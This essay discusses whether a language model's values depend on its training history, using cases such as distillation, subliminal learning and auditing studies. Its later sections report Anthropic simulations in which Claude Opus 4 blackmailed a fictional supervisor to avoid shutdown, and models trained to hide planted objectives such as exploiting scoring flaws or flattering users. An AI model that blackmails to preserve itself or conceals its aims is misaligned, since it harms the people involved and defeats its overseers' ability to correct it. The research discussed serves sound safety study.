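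The simplest way to duplicate a neural network is to copy its weights file. Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, but the copy has its weights because the original had them. Millikan's definition of function explicitly covers copies. Butlin says that an output is an action only if the system "has undergone" the right kind of learning, and that he is talking about particular implementations, not algorithms. Read strictly, this excludes a copy on a second machine, which has not itself undergone any learning. But almost everyone who uses a language model uses a copy, so a theory that excluded copies would apply to few of the models in use. It is more sensible to let a copy inherit the original's history, because the rewards that shaped the original's weights also explain the copy's.

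Chance can produce the same numbers. Programmers often start a learning system with random values, and if they draw three whole numbers between 0 and 10, one system in 1,331 will begin with 9, 10 and 3. That system is a real swamp creature, because it opens the door on its first attempt and picks up the coin though it has never received a point. This will only happen in tiny systems. In a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of drawing a particular set of weights is one in a number about 34 billion digits long. If the programmers generated thousands of random systems and kept the one that played best, it would no longer be a swamp creature, because they would have selected it for its play.

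Nicholas Shea's reply to the Swampman objection is that a creature without a history soon gets functions, because it starts to learn and to keep itself alive. The random system shows how quickly this might happen. When it picks up its first coin, the Q-learning error is 10 − 10 = 0, and when it opens the door, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so learning changes nothing. But if the coin had given no reward, the value of picking it up would have dropped to 5. The value stays at 10 because the reward was 10, and one could say that after a single game, the number is there partly because of what it led to. If the programmers had fixed the numbers at the start, the reward would have made no difference, and the system could play for years without getting a function in this way. Most released language models have fixed weights, so Shea's reply would apply much less to a randomly assembled one than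 to Swampman.

Finally, an engineer could type in the three numbers. On Butlin's view the result would not be an agent, just as his robot with a programmed route through a maze is not. For Millikan, the numbers could have a derived function, which comes from the engineer's purpose. Researchers have edited language models in a similar way. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues calculated a change to a model's weights that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit is close to supervised fine-tuning on one example, since both methods compute a change that makes a chosen output more probable, and neither depends on what happens after the model gives that output. If the engineer tried twenty edits and kept the one whose effects she liked best, her method would begin to look like selection, because the outcome would depend on those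 effects.

### The supervised mimic

Butlin's own test case is a network that learns by imitation to behave like a reinforcement learner. Any such learner's behaviour is a function from situations to actions, so someone who knows the function can write out pairs of situations and actions to use as training examples. The door game has only two pairs, "at the start, open the door" and "in the room, pick up the coin". A network trained on them will play perfectly.

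People have used this possibility to argue that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for agency. Butlin draws the opposite conclusion, because later rewards affected the mimic only through its examples. It would have learned the same way if the room had been empty and the examples a mistake. He concludes that describing the mimic in terms of later rewards is only an interpretation of the function it learned.

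The two systems differ in the present while they can still learn. If the coin becomes worthless, the reinforcement learner will eventually take the sweet, but the mimic will go on opening the door until somebody writes new examples. Someone who thinks that only present capacities matter can therefore agree that only the first system has a goal. Once the developers fix both sets of weights, neither system can adapt, so that explanation no longer works. Butlin still says that only the reinforcement learner is an agent, and in this case his view rests on history alone.

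### Distillation

Developers now produce mimics on a large scale. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, usually because the teacher is too large to run cheaply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model has 671 billion weights and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 example answers with R1's help and used them to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, without any further reinforcement learning. It also trained a Qwen model of the same size as one of these students by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the share of problems that each solved on AIME 2024, an exam for strong American high-school students, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

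| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | Mainly reinforcement | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Imitating R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Reinforcement alone | 47.0% | 91.6% |

The student is only a near-duplicate of R1, and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 per cent of the AIME problems. Still, of the 32-billion-weight models, the one that came closer to R1 never received a reward for solving a problem. On Butlin's view, the weaker model may have the goal of earning reward for right answers, while the stronger one only writes as if it did. The scores measure ability, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has that goal. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win may lose to a program that looks up grandmasters' moves in a table and wants nothing.

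Millikan's theory could treat the student differently. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek had R1 write several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. If R1's habit of checking its steps made those answers correct, then the habit reached the student because it had worked, and on Millikan's definition the student's checking could have the function of producing correct answers. Butlin and Millikan both rely on history, but they can disagree about any model trained on another model's successes, because Butlin looks at how the learner learned and Millikan looks at why the thing it copied was there to copy.

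### Preferences in lists of numbers

An imitator can also pick up tendencies that its examples don't display. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal in fifty different wordings, the copy named the owl 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. A control model trained on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls showed no such change.

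In another experiment, the teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become harmful in other conversations. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with under 1 per cent for the controls.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a coded message about owls. An invented network with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how the effect could arise. Its score for naming owls is the first weight, and its score for a certain list of numbers is the sum of both weights. Raising the first weight to 1 produces a teacher that likes owls, and also raises its score for the list to 1. A student that starts from zero and learns to match the teacher's score for the list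 will raise both weights equally, until each is 0.5. Its score for owls is then 0.5, though it never saw a question about animals. If the score for the list depended on other weights, the student's score for owls would not change. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights, a small step towards matching any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

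The student's training did not reward any answers or depend on the effects of naming one animal rather than another, so on the etiological criterion its preference for owls is a by-product of learning to match numbers. The teacher's preference was not selected for either, since it came from an instruction. But suppose developers had used reinforcement to make the teacher recommend owls. For Millikan, something counts as a copy if, roughly, a difference in the original would have led to a corresponding difference in the copy. If the teacher had preferred eagles, the student would have too, and the researchers found that preferences for other animals also transferred. So the student's preference could be a copy of a selected one and inherit its function through lists of numbers that nobody would connect with animals, though Butlin would still deny that the preference was the student's goal.

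### Functions without a history

Three well-known theories of function avoid these puzzles by ignoring the distant past. Robert Cummins's causal-role theory gives Swampman's heart and Davidson's the same function because both help circulate blood in the same way. But it also gives functions to rain clouds.

The propensity theory, which John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in *Functions* (1987), defines a trait's function as an effect that makes its bearer more likely to survive and reproduce. Functions then depend on future selection, so Swampman's heart has one from its first beat because it will keep Swampman alive. On this theory, a language model's functions would presumably be the effects that make developers likely to keep it. If training rewarded a model for correcting people's mistakes but the public disliked this, correcting mistakes would have a selected-effect function but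 no propensity function, because it would now make developers less likely to keep the model. Flattery might acquire a propensity function on the day of release, before it had pleased anybody.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Mossio, Saborido and Moreno hold that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the trait. A heart pumps blood to the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. Swampman's organs would meet this condition almost immediately. A language model's weights would not, because they stay stored unchanged whatever the model writes. This is close to Heylighen's point that such models don't produce their own components. So under the organizational theory, Swampman's organs have functions and a trained network's weights don't, while the selected-effects theory implies the opposite.

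### Reading goals off present behaviour

One could also give up on functions and identify a system's goals from what it does now. Dung does this in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, following Dennett's view of belief and desire. A system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if it aims for certain states in many different situations and maintains them against disturbance. "Aims for" means only that attributing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control the system's behaviour. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of capturing a queen, but a pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't keep seeking anything. Dung thinks that the best way to predict a large base model is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. None of these attributions depends on where the system came from.

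Dung still gives learning some role. He treats agency as having five dimensions, including planning, and follows Butlin in holding that behaviour which exploits later effects counts towards planning only if the system learned it. His reason is that planning requires flexibility. But flexibility is a present capacity, and Swampman would have it from the start, since it could learn tomorrow that the tap is broken and go to the well.

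Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most of the main theories of desire imply that language agents have desires. These include Stalnaker's theory that desires are dispositions to act, and theories on which a desire is an internal representation with the right content and the right effects. The paper discusses a simulated character who planned a Valentine's Day party, and identifies the character's desire with a sentence in its memory file, because the sentence has a meaning and causes the character to send out invitations.

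Someone who thinks history matters could ask where the sentence gets its meaning. The character's file is in English, and English words mean what they do because of how people have used them. If a disk fault produced the same string of characters by chance, it is unclear that the string would be about a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need a way to exclude compulsions. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to something only if the disposition came from its ordinary reasoning about its aims, rather than, for example, from a drug that hijacks its desires "in an abnormal way". This requires knowing which ways of forming desires are normal. Selected-effects theories offer an account of what is normal, but a theory of present dispositions would need a different one.

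### Implanted values

Philosophers of free will have a similar dispute about people whose values someone else implanted. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after reflection, she values philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values just like Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann and approves of her life on reflection. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not. Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is whether a person identifies with her desires, however she came to have them, so he would treat the two women alike.

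This dispute supports the etiological criterion less than one might expect. Mele and Frankfurt disagree about whether Beth is autonomous, but both assume that she now values philosophy. The story depends on this assumption, because Mele's complaint is that the brainwashers changed what she values. If implanted values are values, then by analogy a hand-edited model could value something, and its history would matter only to a further question, such as whether to hold the model or its developers responsible. A selection theorist can reply that the brainwashers copied Ann's values and worked on a brain that already had concepts and desires with their own history.

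### What history adds when behaviour is the same

If two networks have the same weights and run in the same way, they give the same probabilities to every output for every input, so knowing their histories adds nothing to what we could predict from the weights. In practice, no one can test every input, and near-duplicates can differ on untested ones, so their histories can help us predict what they will do. For example, an imitator trained on recordings of the CoinRun agent may do something unexpected in a level unlike any in the recordings. In the owl experiment, the student's training data alone gave no reason to ask it about animals, but knowing the teacher did. The useful fact was which model the student had learned from, and it would have been just as useful if nothing had ever selected for the teacher's preference.

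History also explains why a system has its dispositions. The trained door-opener opens the door because doing so led to the coin in training, and the randomly generated one opens it because of the values three random numbers happened to take. Papineau's opponents accept this, but they say that selection caused the first system to have its goal without being part of what a goal is. In the same way, an infection can cause a fever but is not part of what a fever is, since a drug can cause one too.

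The best argument for history is that it provides a standard for error. Suppose someone replaces the coin with a button that looks just like it, and all three fixed systems pick up the button. On a selected-effects theory, the trained system has failed, the one with typed-in numbers has failed by its engineer's standard, and the random one has not failed at anything. Rival theories also provide standards for error. Some philosophers hold that a desire is for whatever outcome usually results from it and makes it go away, and by that standard Swampman's thirst is for water. This standard works less well for a language model, which stops when its answer is finished, whether or not the answer pleased anyone.

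The two kinds of standard can also lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. A developer can use the agent's behaviour to predict what it will do next, and what earned its reward to judge whether the training worked, without settling which outcome the agent really values.

Training history matters most when a network's present behaviour doesn't determine what its outputs are about. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) describes a network called SmartCredit, which takes a long list of numbers about a loan applicant and outputs a score between 1 and 1,000. The book proposes that these scores are about credit risk because of the network's causal history, which includes millions of old credit cases. Imagine that a second network learned to score flood risk from rainfall records and, by coincidence, ended up with the same weights. Given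 the same list of numbers, both wrongly output 550. The mistake is about an applicant in one case and a river in the other, and nothing in the weights shows which. The scores' present use could explain the difference, since a bank reads one and a water authority reads the other, but this explanation is hard to extend to values. A bank can decide what a number on its screen stands for, but people cannot make a network value something by deciding to read its outputs that way.

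## Can a model's selection history be recovered from evidence?

Nobody knows for certain why *Stegosaurus* had plates on its back. They may have attracted mates, frightened predators or helped the animal control its temperature, and we can't tell which from the fossils. But few biologists would conclude that the plates had no function. Similarly, the etiological criterion is an account of what makes a disposition a value, and it could be correct even if a model's history were lost and nobody could find out which of its dispositions meet the criterion.

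People who want to know what a particular model values need a criterion they can apply. A developer who has kept the data, the reward programs and some earlier versions of the weights can repeat the training with one thing changed, which palaeontologists cannot do with evolution. Everyone else usually has only the finished model and has to infer its history from its behaviour or weights.

### Comparing versions of one model

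During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. By asking each checkpoint the same questions, they can see when a tendency appeared, as Bhatia and colleagues did with models' opinions on immigration. The checkpoints have to be close together, because a tendency may fade and come back between two of them. With a base model, the developer has to write the question into the start of a document, and the measured rate depends partly on which document they choose. For example, a base model will probably recommend a doctor more often in a hospital leaflet than in a forum thread.

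In a hypothetical example, a developer asks several versions of a model the same questions about symptoms and counts how often each one advises people to see a doctor. The reward in reinforcement learning adds a helpfulness score from a network that imitates raters, a score from a program that looks for factual errors, and a safety score from a network that imitates doctors. After the main run, the developer returns to the fine-tuned checkpoint and repeats the reinforcement learning without the safety score.

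| Version of the model (invented figures) | Answers that recommend a doctor |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 12% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% |
| After reinforcement learning without the safety term | 38% |

Reinforcement learning added 45 percentage points, and 42 of them depend on the safety term. The other 3 might come from the helpfulness or accuracy terms, or from chance, since a model samples different answers in each training run. The developer could check by repeating both runs several times. If the runs with the full reward all ended between 76 and 84 per cent, chance could explain the 3 points but not the 42.

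The checkpoints alone would show only that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, which could be an accident. The repeated run shows which term in the reward contributed to that growth.

The model has one tendency to recommend doctors, and the percentages are not a reason to divide it into a value and a statistical artifact. On Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, the safety term's part in strengthening that tendency is enough to give it a function.

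Removing one term at a time can also mislead. Suppose the raters liked the advice as much as the doctors did. Either term might then have been enough to bring the rate close to 80 per cent, so removing the safety term would change almost nothing, even though it had strengthened the advice throughout the main run. To detect this, the developer would have to remove the terms both separately and together. Three terms give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024, each requiring a separate training run. In practice, developers therefore test one suspected cause at a time, often on a smaller model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of Anthropic's standard process. When researchers there suspect a particular reinforcement learning environment (a type of task with its own scoring), they train with and without it.

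### Which property earned the reward

Even a clear result from the repeated run doesn't show what the advice was selected for. The safety term is a network that takes an answer and outputs a number, which may depend on the advice, a cautious tone, the word "doctor" or length. Removing the safety term removes the reward for all of these at once. We would know that the safety term did the selecting but not which property it selected for, as if we knew that the discs in Sober's toy sorted the balls but not whether they sorted them by size or colour.

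The developer can also vary the properties independently. She writes pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain the advice, makes a short and a long version of each, and scores them all with the safety network. Suppose she gets these average scores, which are also invented.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| No advice to see a doctor | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advice to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0.8 |

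The advice adds 0.5 at any length, while being long adds only 0.1, with or without the advice. Suppose that during training half of the model's answers contained the advice, and that 90 per cent of those were long, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The long answers then averaged 0.75 and the short ones 0.25. Someone who had only the training logs would see a gap of 0.5 and might conclude that the safety term rewarded length, although four-fifths of the gap came from the advice that long answers usually contained.

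This method separates properties that merely occur together, but it can't separate links in the same causal chain, such as the advice and the high score it earned. The developer can't learn from these runs alone, however many she does, whether the model values people seeing a doctor or values a high safety score.

### Tracing single examples

A developer may also want to know which particular texts taught a model something. She could remove one text, train the model again and compare, but nobody can afford to do this for every text. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) starts from a behaviour φ, which can be any number that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the model's error on a chosen set of test questions. The influence of a training example z is the extent to which giving z more or less weight in training changes φ. The usual estimate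 is

−∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) measures how the model's error on z changes as each weight changes. H measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves, and so how much the other examples limit a given change. Dividing ∇L(z) by H therefore shows how far the weights would move if z counted for more. ∇φ converts that movement into a change in the behaviour.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, w, which estimates how often web pages about symptoms recommend a doctor. It learns from ten pages, three of which do. Its error on each page is half the squared difference between w and 1 if the page recommends a doctor, or between w and 0 if it doesn't. The best value of w is 0.3. For one of the three pages that recommend a doctor, ∇L is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. H is 1, and φ is just w, so the influence is 0.7. Each page contributes a tenth of the average error, so the influence estimate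 predicts that removing this page would lower w by 0.07, to 0.23. Retraining on the remaining nine pages would give 2/9, or about 0.22. The influence estimate is slightly wrong but takes almost no computation.

For real networks the calculation is very large, because H has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) applied one to models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model, removed the texts with the highest influence, and trained it again to see whether it got worse. For the smaller model they used 2,000 training texts. They warn that each text matters less as the training set grows, so removing a few has only a marginal effect. The same is true of the one-weight model. If it learned from 10,000 pages, 3,000 of which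 recommended a doctor, removing one of those 3,000 would change w from 0.3 to 0.29993.

Researchers have only begun to test whether influence functions work at anything like the scale of large models, which learn from trillions of tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) presents itself as the first systematic evaluation of them for the pretraining of language models. It splits the training text into one part that contains some property and another that lacks it, so that the researchers know in advance which texts a good estimate should pick out.

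Influence functions have an advantage over reading the data because they depend on how an example changes the weights, not on what it seems to be about. They could in principle flag the lists of numbers that made a model prefer owls. But they suit a fixed collection of texts better than reinforcement learning, where removing one rewarded answer slightly changes the model and therefore the answers it later produces and trains on. A high influence score for a text also doesn't show whether anything was selected. For the etiological criterion, it matters whether the text was a web page or one of the model's own answers that had earned a reward.

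### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used several of these steps. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before, mostly in odd metaphors. With GPT-5.4, the habit had become stronger and was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

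The researchers then compared answers that models had written during reinforcement learning and that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This signal applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but over the course of training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

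This is good evidence that reward strengthened the habit, but it leaves Sober's question open. Playful answers probably contain more goblins than serious ones, so the signal may have rewarded playfulness and increased the goblins only as a side effect. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by "bug" would help settle this, but OpenAI does not report such a test. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which would be true in either case.

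OpenAI also doesn't report training the same model with and without the signal. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but only because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy option. For later training, it removed the signal and filtered out data containing creature words, so a decline in later models will not show how much each measure contributed.

GPT-5.5 has a more complicated history. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was off. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblin habit, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI explains that later training can reuse answers models wrote during reinforcement learning, so a model can learn by imitation a habit that was rewarded at an earlier stage. Some of the selection behind GPT-5.5's goblins may therefore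 have happened in an earlier model. As with the students of DeepSeek's R1, Millikan and Butlin might disagree about how to classify such a habit, but neither could classify it from GPT-5.5's own rewards alone.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic reached the opposite diagnosis for a more serious behaviour. In the simulations described in its *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of runs. Models from several companies sometimes did the same.

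*Teaching Claude why* reports that Anthropic mainly considered two explanations, either that its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and later training had failed to discourage it. Kutasov and colleagues, who report the research in more detail, divide the first explanation in two, because the fault could lie in the training for harmlessness or in the training for capability. They favour the pretraining explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so when it was put in charge of an email account, it may have fallen back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story.

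The evidence comes from several experiments. One varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than as Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. We would expect this if harmlessness training had mostly shaped the character called Claude and left the model's general idea of AIs unchanged.

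They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, followed by some ordinary fine-tuning. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have), the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

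Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Its blackmail rate fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if rewards had taught the model to blackmail. Versions that behaved better at the start of the run, because of the documents or better fine-tuning examples, still behaved better at the end.

The stories are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because reading about well-behaved AIs might make a model behave better whether its bad behaviour came from text or from reward. The reinforcement learning run is a more direct test, but the researchers used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which they thought most likely to reduce the misbehaviour. The run therefore tells us little about whether training on coding or other long tasks had encouraged it. The best argument that such training wasn't the cause is that the tendency was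 already there before any reinforcement learning, after only pretraining and generic fine-tuning. This isn't quite conclusive, because if an earlier Claude model wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, they could have passed on tendencies that nobody would notice by reading them.

I think Kutasov and colleagues are probably right about where the blackmail came from, but the action involved both an end and a means. The prompt had given the model a goal, and in one transcript the model reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve "American interests". Training may have selected the capacity to pursue whatever goal a prompt supplies, while stories about AIs supplied the idea of blackmail. A developer who asks whether the behaviour came from pretraining or reinforcement learning may then get one answer for the end and another for the means.

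The inquiry also shows why a single test is a poor measure of a disposition. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail one, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from more varied material. Comparing checkpoints on the blackmail scenario alone would have suggested that the tendency was gone.

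### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Someone without training records might try to infer the reward from the model's behaviour, much as we infer from someone's walk to the shop that they want something there. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that the technique could also help developers, since nobody can directly see what a reward network has learned to reward.

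Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so inferring a reward from behaviour requires a rule for choosing among them. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour, since no other behaviour would have earned more. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a trained language model's outputs as an expert's demonstrations and uses a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrations as far above the alternatives as possible.

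*IR³* (2026) also uses the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by e raised to the power of its reward, and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If so, the reward for an answer is

log(probability after training / probability before training)

plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a given question. The researchers don't need to calculate these probabilities. They show a new network one answer from the trained model alongside several from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. The score it learns to give each answer is the inferred reward.

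The assumption holds exactly for a model that has reached the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to its starting point, but it can fail for other methods. In the earlier example, raters gave "see a doctor" and "ask a pharmacist" the same reward. If developers use the plain policy gradient and stop when "rest at home" has fallen to 11 per cent, the result is:

| | Rest at home | See a doctor | Ask a pharmacist |
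|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability after training | 11% | 79% | 10% |
| Inferred reward, up to a constant | −1.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The inferred reward for the doctor is about 1 higher than for the pharmacist, because the update rule widened the doctor's initial lead. Correcting for this requires knowing which training method the developers used, which is part of the history being recovered.

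Inverse reinforcement learning would infer the same reward if developers had produced the same change by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 79 per cent of which recommended a doctor. This is a further problem for the etiological criterion, because no reward would have existed and nobody would have selected the model's answers for anything. At best, the method can show what a model would have been rewarded for if it had learned from reward.

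### Traces of fine-tuning

Weights may preserve evidence of training that behaviour doesn't reveal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this evidence in activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. They gave 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the activations in its middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two versions. The paper reports that this average contained readable traces of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

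The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers translated it into words and also added it to the model's activations as the model wrote. A model they had fine-tuned on documents containing false facts about baking produced words like "culinary". Another had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, as in the owl experiment, so nobody could have found the preference by reading the training data. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

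The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could use these traces to work out what a model had been trained on. They used 33 models that had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a love of cats. With the traces, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models when it could ask five questions, and for 82 per cent when it could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39 per cent, even with fifty questions.

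These models are unusually easy cases because each was fine-tuned on a single subject. A model can reduce its error a little by keeping that subject active all the time, and the method seems to detect this. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent reached a passing grade on average. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a base model into an assistant, left little or no trace. Commercial models go through this kind of training, so the method would probably miss most of what shaped them. It also requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which companies that release only the finished model don't provide. All 33 models learned by imitation, so the experiment shows that activations can reveal the subject of a model's training, but not that they can reveal whether reward selected anything.

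### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well investigators uncover a model's aims by planting an aim and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

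Four teams are too few to show which methods work, and no team can repeat the challenge, because after the first attempt it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to settle too early on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Success depended largely on tools for examining the network's internal workings and a tool for searching its training data by meaning. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agents on the same model, so these success rates may be too high.

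Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each had one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each tendency by fine-tuning the model on either conversations in which it displayed the tendency or documents saying that it had the tendency. They then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model.

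The investigator was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool took the model out of its assistant role by having a second AI system write the beginnings of many documents, which the model continued as a base model would. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped less, and slightly lowered the success rate when the training against confessing had been more thorough. The investigators' average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model, which had learned from documents, to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations.

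In one case, the investigator recovered part of the training data. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An investigator that only chatted with them rarely noticed, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, and the users they invented often said they were from Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the tendency in 15 of 16 attempts for a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for one trained on conversations.

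These investigators had to name a tendency but not say how it arose. The same 14 tendencies appeared in models with two different histories, so a correct answer did not require telling the histories apart. The researchers had also planted the tendencies by training the models to imitate text, not by rewarding the models' own answers. An investigator could therefore have found all 14 without finding anything that Butlin would call a goal.
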